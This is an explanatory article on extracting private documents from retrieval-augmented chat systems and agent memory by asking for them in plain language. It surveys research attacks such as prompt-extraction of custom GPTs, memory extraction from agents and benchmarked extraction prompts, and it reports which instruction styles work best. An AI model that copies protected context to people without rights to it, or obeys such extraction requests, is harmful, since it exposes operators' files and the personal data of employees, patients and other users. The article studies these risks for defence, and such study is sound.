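# Extracting earlier documents from a retrieval-augmented chat by asking for them

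## How document chat works and what counts as extraction

A document chat is a program that answers typed questions from a collection of files. A company might set one up over its product manuals or personnel rules, and general chatbots offer the same service for files that a user uploads. The program uses a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model was usually not trained on the files, so the program looks up passages that seem relevant and places them in the model's input next to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a company change the answers by swapping files, without retraining anything. But it also puts a copy of the company's text in the model's input each time somebody asks a question, and a user can often get that copy back by asking for it in ordinary language.

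### One question, step by step

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, which happens before anyone asks a question, the application cleans the files and cuts them into passages called chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. The vectors go into a database built for similarity search, which also keeps the original text of each chunk. *Retrieval*, OpenAI's documentation for a commercial service of this kind, gives a default chunk length of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks. With these defaults, nearly every word of a long file is in the index twice.

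NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a small example in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The operator (whoever runs the chat) has used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before anything users type, to tell the model to be a concise financial assistant. A user has asked for the net income of a company named ACME in the first quarter of 2020 and received a figure. The user then asks what "their" operating cash flow was.

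The retriever, the component that picks chunks, turns the question into a vector and looks for the closest stored vectors. Vectors are close when their texts have similar meanings, even if they share no words. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% for semantic similarity, while a sentence about eating a moon cake has 40% keyword similarity but only 28% semantic similarity. The service returns at most ten results by default, and a developer can raise that limit to fifty. In the ACME example, the retriever returns two documents about the company's first-quarter results.

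The application then joins the system prompt, the chunks, the earlier turns and the new message into one text, called the context, which is everything the model receives for one reply. The model keeps no record between replies, so the application sends the earlier turns again each time. Without them, "their" would refer to nobody. A session is a series of turns that share a history.

Chat software labels each message with a role such as system or user, which makes the parts look more separate than they are. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains to developers, a chat model does nothing except continue a sequence of tokens, and the software converts the labelled messages into that one sequence before the model sees them. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, write the simplest case, with no history, as a probability:

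$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta\big(x_i \mid [R_D(q);\, q;\, x_{<i}]\big)$$

Here *q* is the user's message, and *R_D(q)* is the text that the retriever returns from the collection *D*. The answer consists of the tokens *x*, each of which depends on the ones before it, and *θ* is the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The retrieved text and the user's message both appear to the right of the bar, one after the other. Neither the formula nor a plain prompt pipeline (the steps that assemble the context, call the model and return its reply) has a way to mark text that the model may use but must not repeat.

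### When a request becomes extraction

Conversational extraction means getting text out of the context by typing a request into the chat, with no other tool. The text must already be in the context or be something the retriever can fetch into it, and the person asking must have no right to it.

A chunk that the application loaded two turns ago may still be in the session's history, and one well-aimed question can retrieve a chunk that nobody has asked about yet. Qi and colleagues define an attack as an input that makes the model's output reconstruct the retrieved text, and they describe the attacker's larger goal as rebuilding the whole collection through many such inputs. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates attackers who want one record they can already name from attackers who explore and collect whatever they find.

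Nothing in the pipeline determines whether the asker has a right to the text. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. They define disclosure as the release or reconstruction of such content beyond those limits. Including reconstruction matters because a close paraphrase of a contract can harm its owner as much as a copy, though copies are far easier to count. NIST describes the same kind of disclosure, in which a user asks for and obtains long passages of PDF text that the operator wanted the model to summarise in general terms.

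The same request is often harmless. Someone who uploads a lease and asks for the repairs clause word for word is using the product as intended. OpenAI's *How do I delete files I upload?* tells ChatGPT users that the content drawn from their file stays accessible for the life of the conversation and that only they can see it. The same request may be extraction if it comes from a stranger who has joined the session, or if the files belong to the operator. The wording can be identical, so telling the two apart requires knowing whose text it is and who is asking.

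In November 2023 OpenAI's customers were building custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which a creator could attach files for the model to consult. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported that users could get those files by asking politely, and the upload page soon carried a warning that conversations "may include file contents". A builder who posted *Is it expected that users can open Knowledge Base JSON files* on OpenAI's forum wanted the GPT to answer questions from files that no user could see. Another member replied that builders should treat everything a custom GPT can access as public. By that builder's expectation, a user who asks for the files is extracting them, but a builder who saw the warning and uploaded files anyway seems to have given up most of that claim. OpenAI is now retiring the product (OpenAI's *GPTs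 in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard date for affected Enterprise workspaces), but expectations can conflict in this way wherever one person supplies the files and another asks the questions.

NIST calls the ability to send messages "query access". It lists two stronger powers separately: control over the documents that the model will read, and control over the model's weights. Query access is easy to get, and the attacker does not need to know much about the system. The attacker in *SNAPRAG* (2026) starts with no information about the embedding model, the retriever, the language model, or the size and subject of the collection. That attacker does run software on their own computer to generate the queries, so "only a message" includes automated queries as well as those a person types by hand.

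The condition still rules out a good deal. *When GPT Spills the Tea* identifies five routes through which custom GPTs leaked information about their files, and only two, retrieval and prompts, clearly fit the definition. The other three are metadata, GPT initialisation and the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. A file title in a GPT's metadata leaks without any answer from the model. Sandbox downloads are a borderline case because the user may well type a request for them, but receives the original file from a disk rather than text from the context.

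Membership inference doesn't count as extraction for a different reason, which is that the attacker obtains no new text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes one version, in which the attacker already has a document, blanks out parts of it and judges from the model's attempts to fill the gaps whether the collection contains it. Learning that a document is in the collection can still be damaging, for example if the collection holds patient files.

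### Who loses

Most of this research treats the operator who owns the collection as the victim. Qi and colleagues explicitly take the operator's perspective, with an outsider trying to rebuild a private datastore, and the forum builder worried about proprietary data faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Extraction may also harm others, because the files may describe employees, patients or customers who never used the chat, or reproduce other people's work. *When GPT Spills the Tea* classes 28.80% of the leaked files it examined as copyrighted.

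Extraction can also harm another user of the same session. Suppose several people share one chat, or an application keeps one history for all of them. One person uploads a draft contract, and a colleague who shouldn't see it asks what the earlier document contained. Bodea and colleagues point out that a user can also retrieve sensitive material from previous exchanges by accident. This still counts as extraction, because the definition does not require malice.

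Extraction may also expose what someone wrote in an earlier session, perhaps weeks ago. Some applications store prompts and replies for varying lengths of time and later retrieve them into a context. Bodea and colleagues warn that a different user could then trigger references to those exchanges. They base this warning on a review of 72 papers and did not test it themselves. They also found few protections that consider what each user is entitled to know.

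### Leaks that look similar

A language model can also recite passages from its training data. This text comes from the model's weights, so no document needs to be in the context. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats the document collection as an additional channel for extraction, alongside older attacks that recover training data or copy the model itself. The distinction matters because an operator can remove a file from a collection, whereas NIST reports that attackers have recovered supposedly "unlearned" data from models.

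If a chat returns a page of a famous novel, it is hard to tell from the outside whether the page came from the retrieved documents or from the model's training data. To separate the two, Qi and colleagues filled their collection with 1,165 English Wikipedia articles created after November 1, 2023, which were probably too recent for the tested models to have trained on. Text that the models copied from those articles almost certainly came from the context. The team then swapped in the Harry Potter books, and the overlap between the output of three Llama 2 models and the retrieved text rose by 9.42 points on average. (The measure was ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of one text reappears in another in the same order.) They suspect that text from a model's training data is easier to extract. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because they do not know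 what Llama 2 trained on and they also changed the questions, from old trivia unrelated to the articles to questions that GPT-4 wrote about the books. Still, a test that uses famous texts may well overstate how easily a company's private files would leak.

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the application later feeds to the model. NIST's example is an email assistant that reads a malicious message and forwards other emails to the attacker's inbox. The attacker never types into the chat, and the person who does is often the victim. In conversational extraction, the attacker is the user typing into the chat, and the documents need not contain any malicious instructions. NIST traces both attacks to the same weakness, that data and instructions reach the model through one channel, and a hidden instruction can also target private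 text. But indirect injection requires control over a document, so screening incoming files does not stop a user who simply asks for private text. Xu and colleagues put the two in separate categories. Of the 64 attack papers they collected, 16 deal mainly with extracting private knowledge and 42 with planting malicious content in the collection beforehand.

News coverage probably most often confuses extraction with plain exposure of stored chats, where no model takes part in the leak. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that on August 2, 2026, the outlet's researchers found a storage bucket, a container for files on Microsoft's Azure cloud, that anyone on the internet could open. It belonged to 302.ai, which gives customers access to many companies' language models, and held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Most of the volume was images, video and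 audio, but there were also more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts and replies, some from a manufacturer's customer support bot, and documents that users had apparently uploaded for analysis. The researchers notified 302.ai on August 11, and the bucket was closed on September 8. They have no evidence that anyone malicious downloaded the data, but they can't rule it out.

The Claude case of July 2026 involved even less of a break-in. Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a share button that puts a snapshot of a conversation at its own web address. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of these snapshots on Google, some reportedly containing names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. Only chats that users had chosen to share were affected. *Users' Claude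 creations are showing up in Google search* (Axios, 2026) adds that documents and small apps made with Claude still appeared in search results on the Monday after the conversations had gone.

Business Standard, citing WIRED, reports that the shared pages were listed because Anthropic had used a robots.txt file to ask search engines not to crawl them but had not added a "noindex" tag to ask that they not be listed. Google can list a page that robots.txt blocks if other pages link to it, as Search Engine Journal notes. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* now states that every shared page carries the tag and that a snapshot leaves out attached files, though any passage Claude quoted from a file in a reply would presumably remain.

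Anthropic's spokesperson said that users who share a conversation make it public, while TechSpot objected that the product never clearly warned them about search engines. Ravindra Baviskar of the security firm Sophos told Business Standard that the episode involved no exploit or attacker and was a failure of design and default settings. By his description, it has little in common with extraction. Improving the model's behavior or filtering its replies would not have helped, because the readers were opening web pages.

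However, stored chats can also become open to extraction. Bodea and colleagues warn that when a system keeps its replies in logs or conversation histories, later queries may retrieve them. An archive like the one at 302.ai is an exposure problem while it is only in a storage bucket, but once an application feeds it back into prompts, anyone who can type into the chat may be able to extract it by asking.

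## Where earlier documents are kept and who can reach them

A language model keeps no record between replies, so it has only the history that the application sends. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers can include "synthetic" earlier replies that Claude never produced. An earlier document is therefore whatever text the application puts into the context on the current turn. Who can reach it depends on where the application stores the text between turns and whose questions cause the application to send or fetch it again.

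### Turns sent again word for word

The simplest application stores the list of messages and sends the whole list with each new one. OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that the company can also store the list for the developer, either as a chain in which each request includes the previous response's ID or as a conversation object with its own ID. The model receives the same text either way, and OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input in a chain at every turn.

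OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. Its conversation objects have no such limit, and developers can reuse them across sessions and devices. These objects can contain tool outputs, such as search results, as well as messages. Anthropic is testing an equivalent, the message thread, which expires five minutes after its last request. Anthropic deletes the thread within an hour of its last use. With any of these, a person who can add a message to the conversation gets a reply from a model that has received the earlier turns.

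Suppose that a team shares one chat thread, and that the application can use at most 32,000 tokens of context. The system prompt takes up 2,000 tokens. At the start a manager loads a salary table of 6,000 tokens, and each turn (a question and its reply) adds 1,500. A colleague who has no right to see the salaries joins at turn 5. At turn *n* the context contains

$$2{,}000 + 6{,}000 + 1{,}500\,n$$

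tokens, which comes to exactly 32,000 at turn 16. Turn 17 would bring it to 33,500, so something has to go. If the application always keeps the system prompt and drops the oldest other item first, it drops the table. The colleague therefore has twelve turns, from 5 to 16, in which the table is in the context and a plain request may bring it out.

Hiding the first four turns from the colleague's screen would not help, because the list of messages an application displays is separate from the list it sends to the model, and only the list sent to the model affects the reply.

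The colleague loses access at turn 17 because of the token limit, not because anyone chose that point. A larger limit would keep the table available for longer. OpenAI gives a context window (the maximum for one request) of 128,000 tokens for a GPT-4o model from August 2024, which would keep the table in the context through turn 80.

A post in *Conversations API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's reference page: by default, a request that is too long fails with an error, and OpenAI drops items from the beginning of the conversation only if the developer has chosen a setting called "auto". Under the default, the team's chat thread would stop working at turn 17 with the table still in it, and the developer would have to decide what to remove. According to the same post, OpenAI keeps storing every turn after the older ones no longer fit, so the table could presumably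 come back if the developer later switched to a model with a larger window.

Dropping the table does not remove what earlier replies quoted from it. Suppose the manager asked about the five highest salaries at turn 4. Without the table, the context has room for twenty turns, so that reply stays in it through turn 23. For seven turns after the table is gone, the colleague can still get those five salaries by asking about them.

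ChatGPT's group chats were a close commercial parallel. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT group chats now lets your friends and AI join forces* reported that adding people to an existing chat copied the conversation into a new group chat, so newcomers presumably received the earlier turns. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* states that nobody has been able to create or join a group chat since July 9, 2026. Existing members can still open the messages and files, and those outside the UK can keep sending messages for now.

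### Summaries of old turns

Cutting the oldest text from a chat loses earlier context, which annoys users, so many applications shorten that text instead. Google's *Manage application history* suggests sending either a sliding window of recent turns or a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes its version, compaction, in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns, while the most recent ones can stay word for word. When the conversation grows long again, the application can repeat the process on a history that already begins with a summary.

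Suppose that at turn 17 of the team's thread, the application replaces the table and the first twelve turns with a 1,000-token summary. The context shrinks to 10,500 tokens, which leaves room until turn 31. No request can then recover a row of the table unless the summary or a recent turn contains it. But the summary may well include the salary range, or the names of the two people whose pay the manager was worried about. Those facts can pass from one summary to the next with no fixed point at which they drop out, so the colleague might still obtain them at turn 60, long after simply cutting old turns would have removed the table.

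This can be better or worse for the people in the table, depending on which details the summariser selects or is instructed to keep. Anthropic lets developers replace the default instructions. A developer would usually do that to preserve details needed in later turns, and those are often the sensitive ones. Most of the summary will also be paraphrased, so a test that looks for copied text could miss the leak.

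The operator may not be able to check what a compacted history still contains. OpenAI also has a compaction feature, but it returns the summary as an encrypted item that OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The compacted history can also include items retained from the old one. A person reviewing the team's thread could not search the encrypted item for salaries, and would have to question the model to find out what it can still recover. OpenAI's sample code triggers compaction at 200,000 tokens. With that setting and a model that allowed it, the original table would stay in the team's context until turn 129.

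### Files searched again at each turn

An uploaded file usually remains available after that turn, because the application searches its chunks again for each new question. In the documentation for its older Assistants API, OpenAI gives the example of a user attaching Apple's annual report to a message. The file goes into a vector store (a searchable index of chunks) that belongs to the thread. By default, the store expires after seven days without activity, so a team that uses its thread every weekday would never reach the limit.

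Stores that a developer creates directly can last longer. The developer can set a store to expire between 1 and 365 days after its last activity, according to OpenAI's *Vector stores*. An answer in the forum thread *Need to understand retention of files for vector search* states that a store without an expiry remains until somebody deletes it.

If the salary table is in a store like this, turn 17 hardly matters, because the colleague can ask about salaries at turn 40 and have the retriever fetch the relevant chunks even after the application has dropped the table from the history. The colleague does not need to know that the manager ever loaded it. With the default settings described earlier (chunks of 800 tokens that overlap by 400, and at most ten results), the table becomes fourteen chunks. If all ten results come from the table, they cover at least 4,400 of its 6,000 tokens, so one question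 could bring back most of the table. A second question with a different emphasis might well bring back the rest.

Retrieved text can become part of the conversation history. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a way to limit this. Once the context passes a chosen size, the method clears older tool results, such as file contents, before the prompt reaches Claude. This removes the copy in the prompt but doesn't stop a tool from reading the file again when somebody asks.

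ChatGPT's shared projects, a commercial product, work much like the team's thread with a searchable file. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on anything in a shared project, including members' chats and uploaded files. It can do this in a new chat, so a member does not have to join the conversation where the file first came up. Members can also branch a teammate's chat and continue it themselves.

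Members at both access levels can see the project's files, so a member who asks the chat for a file word for word is not extracting anything they couldn't already see. The owner decides who gets this access when inviting people to the project. An owner on a personal plan can open a project to any signed-in ChatGPT user who has the link, and a project on a Pro account can have 100 collaborators. An owner could easily upload a salary table meant for three people and forget that twenty other members can see it.

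Deleting the file removes it from the project for everyone, but other copies of its text may remain. If a user saves a reply that quotes the file as a project source, the quotation becomes part of a separate document that ChatGPT can use in later chats. Members who leave can take copies of their own chats, including passages that ChatGPT quoted in them. OpenAI removes deleted projects from its systems within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep them, but a copy that a former member made earlier is in that member's account.

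### Memory stores

Some applications also carry text from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories, which are facts ChatGPT keeps about a user, from ChatGPT's use of the user's chat history. Users can switch off either, or use a temporary chat that does not create or update memories. A reference to an old chat may bring in more about a document than a saved memory, which may contain only a sentence about it.

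By design, only the person who supplied this material can retrieve it, and OpenAI keeps it out of shared spaces. Shared projects cannot use a member's memories from outside the project, and OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* stated that group chats do not use personal memory either. Chats within one account are less separate. On most plans, including Business, chats in a project with default memory settings can refer to conversations elsewhere in the account, and those conversations can refer to the project's chats. A manager who discussed the salary table in one chat could therefore see figures from it in another, which is harmless unless someone else is looking at the screen.

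The risk is greater if one store serves several people. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) measures it with an attack called MEXTRA. The attack targeted two research agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code, and RAP shops on a simulated retail website. Each ran on GPT-4o and had a memory of 200 records, which paired earlier requests with the agent's solutions. The requests came from a hospital dataset and a shopping dataset rather than live users.

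When a new request arrives, EHRAgent copies the four most similar records into the context as worked examples, and RAP copies three. The attacker wanted to recover the stored requests, since a clinician's question can reveal what is wrong with a patient, but could only type prompts to the agent. GPT-4 wrote 30 different attack prompts for each agent, telling it to return the earlier requests in a form it could deliver, such as a search on the shopping site. Each agent had 200 stored requests, and the prompts recovered 50 from EHRAgent (25%) and 26 from RAP (13%).

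The agents revealed nearly everything that reached their contexts. Retrieval limited the attack, since the prompts retrieved only 55 different records from EHRAgent and 27 from RAP. Thirty prompts could in principle have retrieved 120 different EHRAgent records, but they were so similar that they kept retrieving the same ones.

For the same reason, the amount an agent leaked depended heavily on how it measured similarity. EHRAgent uses edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, while RAP compares embeddings. When the researchers swapped the methods, EHRAgent leaked 20 requests instead of 50, and RAP leaked 46 instead of 26. With 50 prompts instead of 30, agents using edit distance leaked more than 30% of the stored requests and agents using embeddings leaked more than 10%, and the totals were still rising.

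EHRAgent leaked 31 requests from a memory of 50 records and 59 from a memory of 500. The researchers conclude that a larger memory carries a higher risk, which is right about the total number of requests leaked. But the share fell from 62% to 12%, so any one person's request was much less likely to leak from the larger memory. An attacker with more prompts, or more varied ones, would narrow that gap.

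All these figures assume that the agents have no session control, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Several users may therefore share a session, and the memory holds everyone's requests. If each user had a separate store, the same prompts would have returned only the attacker's own requests. The results are good evidence about agents with pooled memory, and they suggest that a model will rarely withhold such records once it has them. They don't show that one ChatGPT user can read another's memories. Commercial services commonly bind each user's memory to that user's identifier. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Isolated but Exposed* that this blocks other users, but that a malicious tool can still collect a user's records when the agent includes them in its calls to that tool.

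It also matters whether the identifier stands for a person or an agent. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for the memory operations of different agents, and its reference store filters every search by an agent's identifier. A search returns five records by default and at most 1,000, and the store logs every search. But the store doesn't limit how often a caller may search or require approval for reading. According to the proposal's threat analysis, a caller with the right identifier can extract everything the agent has stored. If a single agent served the whole team in the earlier example, filtering by the agent's identifier would not separate the colleague from the manager.

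### An index shared by all users

A company-wide document chat usually has one index for everybody. Documents stay in it until the operator removes them, and anyone who can ask a question can make the retriever search them. An "earlier" document here is one that somebody loaded before the question arrived, perhaps a year before, even if nobody has mentioned it in the current session. If the manager's salary table were in this index, the colleague and every other employee could ask about it without joining the team's thread. The better a question described the table, the more likely the table would be to enter the context. To prevent this, the application would have to check each asker's access rights before retrieval.

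Operators cannot always remove sensitive details from the index beforehand. Bodea and colleagues point out that the retriever may need personal information to find the right chunk, so the protection then has to come after retrieval. A personnel chat, for example, has to be able to search for employees by name. They therefore distinguish leaks of the stored dataset from leaks of retrieved chunks, and they found that few of the papers they reviewed explicitly stated which kind of leak their methods were meant to prevent. An operator who reads that a method "prevents leakage in RAG" should probably ask whether it protects the stored files, the chunks in the prompt, or users' earlier messages.

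### Replies from the wrong session

In all the cases above, the application sends the model the text its developers designed it to send. A platform can also mix up sessions by mistake, for example by attaching one user's stored history to another user's request. The result may look the same to the recipient, but the cause is a software fault, and it can happen without the recipient asking for anything.

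The security company Knostic has published an unconfirmed report of a possible fault of this kind. In *GPT-5 “Retry” Behavior and Cross-Session Context Contamination*, Aharon reports that testers sent ChatGPT a message that was too long and then clicked Retry. ChatGPT had rejected the message without saving it, and the retry request did not include the text. The server apparently rebuilt a context from an identifier and cached data, and the reply was unrelated to the original message. Knostic saw this across several accounts, with a different reply each time.

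That is decent evidence of a bug in the Retry button, but weak evidence that text crossed between users. A model that receives an empty or incomplete prompt will still produce text, which will often seem to come from another conversation. Aharon does not describe a better test, which would be to put a distinctive made-up phrase into one account's chat and look for it in replies to a second account. Knostic had not confirmed any exposure of sensitive user data, and it calls its account of the cause speculative. It also sells a product, which it advertises at the end of the report as protection against this problem.

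## How a plain-language request draws documents out

The manager's salary table that the colleague wants may already be in the context, or the retriever may still have to fetch it. A request that works in both cases names a topic, which determines what the retriever fetches, and includes an instruction that gets the model to disclose the text it has received. If the text is already in the context, the instruction is enough.

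### A topic and an instruction

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* writes the attacker's message in round *t* as

$$Q^t=\mathrm{concat}(I^t,\,C)$$

where *I* is the topic (the paper's term is "information") and *C* is the instruction ("command"). An attacker who wants a whole collection changes the topic in every round to reach new chunks and can leave the instruction as it is. The retriever and the model may both receive the whole message, but each responds to a different part of it. The retriever only compares vectors and can't obey an instruction, while a topic alone gives the model no reason to copy anything.

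The instruction can simply be a question. IKEA, one of the attacks in the benchmark, sends ordinary-looking questions and collects the answers. The colleague could likewise ask who earns the most and receive a name and a figure without requesting a copy of a document. But such answers are mostly paraphrases and leave out whatever the question did not cover. A request for the text itself can reveal details the attacker would not have thought to ask about.

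The benchmark compared four kinds of explicit instruction, and even a bare request to repeat the context generally worked. Adding an order to disregard all earlier instructions before the request lowered the success rate, apparently because such phrases often trigger the models' safety mechanisms. A role-play scenario did better than the bare request, and detailed step-by-step directions did best. An attempt counted as successful if a judging model rated the reply informative and the retriever had returned at least one chunk the attacker wanted, so the ranking covers partial and paraphrased answers as well as copies.

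### Measuring a leak

Qi and colleagues also put their definition of an attack in symbols. If *Gen* is the whole RAG system and *R_D(q)* is again the text retrieved for an input *q*, the attacker designs *q* so that the output

$$z=\mathrm{Gen}\big(R_D(q),\,q\big)$$

reconstructs the retrieved text *R_D(q)*. The input appears twice because it both selects the text and asks for it. The definition leaves out text from earlier turns, but extending it is easy. If *H* is the conversation history, the output becomes

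$$z=\mathrm{Gen}\big(H,\,R_D(q),\,q\big)$$

and the attacker succeeds if it reconstructs a protected part of *H*. What the retriever returns on that turn then matters very little.

"Reconstructs" needs a measure, and most of these studies use ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If *c* is the source chunk, *r* is the reply and LCS is the length of that sequence, then

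$$\text{recall}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(r,c)}{|c|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(r,c)}{|r|}$$

Suppose a chunk reads "Dana Reyes earns 90,000 pounds a year", and the model replies, "According to the table, Dana Reyes earns 90,000 a year before tax." The reply repeats six of the chunk's seven words in order, so recall is 6/7, or 0.86. Precision is 6/12, or 0.50, because only six of the reply's 12 words match. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.63. Recall is the more useful number for measuring leaks, since a long reply that contains the whole chunk still leaks it.

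A reply of "Her salary is 90,000" reveals the same secret but has a recall of only 0.14. ROUGE-L therefore detects copies well but often misses paraphrases. Researchers also choose different cut-offs for what counts as a leak, from a recall of 0.5 to 0.9, so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Early tests on open models and custom GPTs

Qi and colleagues first tried their attack on ten models with freely available weights, ranging from about 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The retriever searched the new Wikipedia articles described earlier. They used 230 old trivia questions as topics and told the model to copy the text before the question, where the application had put the retrieved chunks. The questions had little to do with the articles, but this hardly mattered because a retriever with no minimum similarity returns its closest matches however poor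 they are, which gives the model something to copy.

The average ROUGE-L score was 80.4 out of 100 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 83.6 for the middle one and 89.6 for the largest. Qwen1.5-72B scored 99.2, which is close to perfect copying. SOLAR-10.7B had the lowest score, 46.1. All ten models had some training in refusing harmful requests, but that training evidently did little to prevent the copying.

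The amount that leaked also depended on how the operator had split the files. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the model copied more text when more was retrieved. For the same total amount of retrieved text, it copied more from one long chunk than from eight short ones, and more from chunks that ended at the end of a sentence than from chunks that stopped in the middle. The researchers suggest that coherent text is easier for the model to copy. If so, a setting that an operator chooses to improve answers may also help an attacker.

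The same instruction failed on OpenAI's custom GPTs, which returned nothing or refused. So the researchers asked the GPTs for their system prompts and found in them the name of the internal tool that searched the uploaded files. Their new request told the GPT to run that tool on a given topic and show the result. In March 2024 they tried it on 25 GPTs from OpenAI's store, in fields such as law, finance and medicine, using questions that each GPT suggested about its own subject as the topics. Seventeen leaked text from their files on the first query and the other eight on the second. The queries extracted an average of about 750 words each.

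A sample of 25 with no failures is strong evidence that the attack usually worked at the time, but it is also compatible with a true success rate of about 89%. The researchers presumably couldn't check the output against the original files, since other people had built the GPTs.

In a second experiment, the researchers measured how much of a known text they could recover with 100 queries. They recovered 41.73% of a 77,000-word book, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from a GPT that held the whole series. From a GPT that held their collection of Wikipedia articles, 1,569,000 words in all, they recovered 3.22%. The Wikipedia attack recovered more text despite the lower percentage, about 50,500 words compared with about 32,000 from the book. At 750 words per query, 100 queries could return at most 75,000 words, which is nearly the whole book but less than 5% of the articles.

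The attackers also had different prior knowledge in the two attacks. For the book, they had the GPT write questions covering every chapter, and the text was probably in the model's training data. For the articles, they assumed no knowledge of the contents and asked the GPT for questions covering most of its knowledge. The two results reflect collection size, prior knowledge and training data together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

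Later work on custom GPTs found lower and less certain success rates. *When GPT Spills the Tea* cites a test by Su and colleagues in which requests for files succeeded on 41.2% of 1,000 GPTs. It notes that such studies usually counted a reply as a leak if it gave a file's name or contents, without checking that the file existed. Its researchers could check replies against the real file titles, which they had found in the traffic between the browser and OpenAI's server. The accuracy of the titles in the replies was 0.842 for GPTs that could run code and 0.654 for those that could not. Some GPTs listed only some of their files, and others invented files.

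The test covered titles rather than passages, so it doesn't show how much of a leaked page would be genuine. An attacker who receives a plausible page from an unknown file can't tell from the reply whether the text is real either. The study's much higher figure of 95.95% is for downloading original files from the code sandbox, which is a different flaw.

### Six attacks on newer models

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks under the same conditions. They tested fourteen models, six of them in the main comparison, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. These are no longer the newest models, but they are far closer to current products than Llama 2. The four collections held 5,183 scientific documents, 3,633 medical ones, 57,638 financial ones and 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron. In each run the attacker sent 200 queries and saw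 only the replies. The attacker did not know how the system worked but could guess the collection's general subject.

The framework treats the topic and the instruction as separate parts that a researcher can swap. It scores them separately too. Let *N* be the number of queries and *k* the number of chunks that each one retrieves. For query *i*, let *C_i* be the retrieved chunks and *L_i* those that leaked, meaning that the reply had a ROUGE-L recall above 0.5 against them. Then

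$$\text{trigger rate}=\frac{\#\{i: L_i\neq\varnothing\}}{N},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_i C_i\right|}{kN},\qquad \text{cumulative leakage}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_i L_i\right|}{kN}$$

The trigger rate is the share of queries that made the model copy at least one chunk, and it depends mostly on the instruction. Coverage is the number of different chunks the retriever returned, divided by the maximum it could have returned, and it depends mostly on the topics. Cumulative leakage is the number of different chunks the attacker received.

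Suppose 200 queries retrieve five chunks each, for a total of 1,000. If only 600 of these are different because of repeats, coverage is 60%. If half of the queries make the model copy everything it received, and those queries find new chunks at the same rate as the rest, the attacker gets about 300 different chunks. Cumulative leakage is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Zhang and colleagues found that this product was close to the measured leakage in most of their tests.

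Two of the attacks, PoR and RAG-Thief, use plain-language requests to extract text from the Enron emails. PoR explores the collection with keywords, and its prompt tells the chat model to give a short answer and then copy the retrieved text. RAG-Thief finds new topics by continuing passages it has already extracted, and its prompt tells the model to copy the text before answering.

| Model | Attack | Trigger rate | Coverage | Product | Measured leakage |
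|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | PoR | 99.0% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | RAG-Thief | 4.0% | 57.6% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | PoR | 12.0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | RAG-Thief | 97.3% | 74.8% | 72.8% | 64.4% |

The product is only approximate, and for DeepSeek-V3 it is too high under both attacks, partly because a query counts as triggered even if the model copies just one of the retrieved chunks. But it explains why PoR nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 and rarely on DeepSeek-V3. The retriever found many different emails in both cases, but GPT-5.1 copied them far more often.

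The two models also responded to the attacks in opposite ways. Testing only with PoR might have made DeepSeek-V3 seem fairly safe, and testing only with RAG-Thief would have done the same for GPT-5.1. A low score on one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep documents private, because a different instruction may get a very different result.

The old instruction from Qi and colleagues was one of the six, paired with topics that a language model generated. It still worked on the much newer GPT-5.1, which copied text in 77.5% to 99.5% of queries, depending on the collection. These runs used test systems without added filters, so they show what the models will do, but a finished product may have other protections. Custom GPTs refused the same instruction in 2024.

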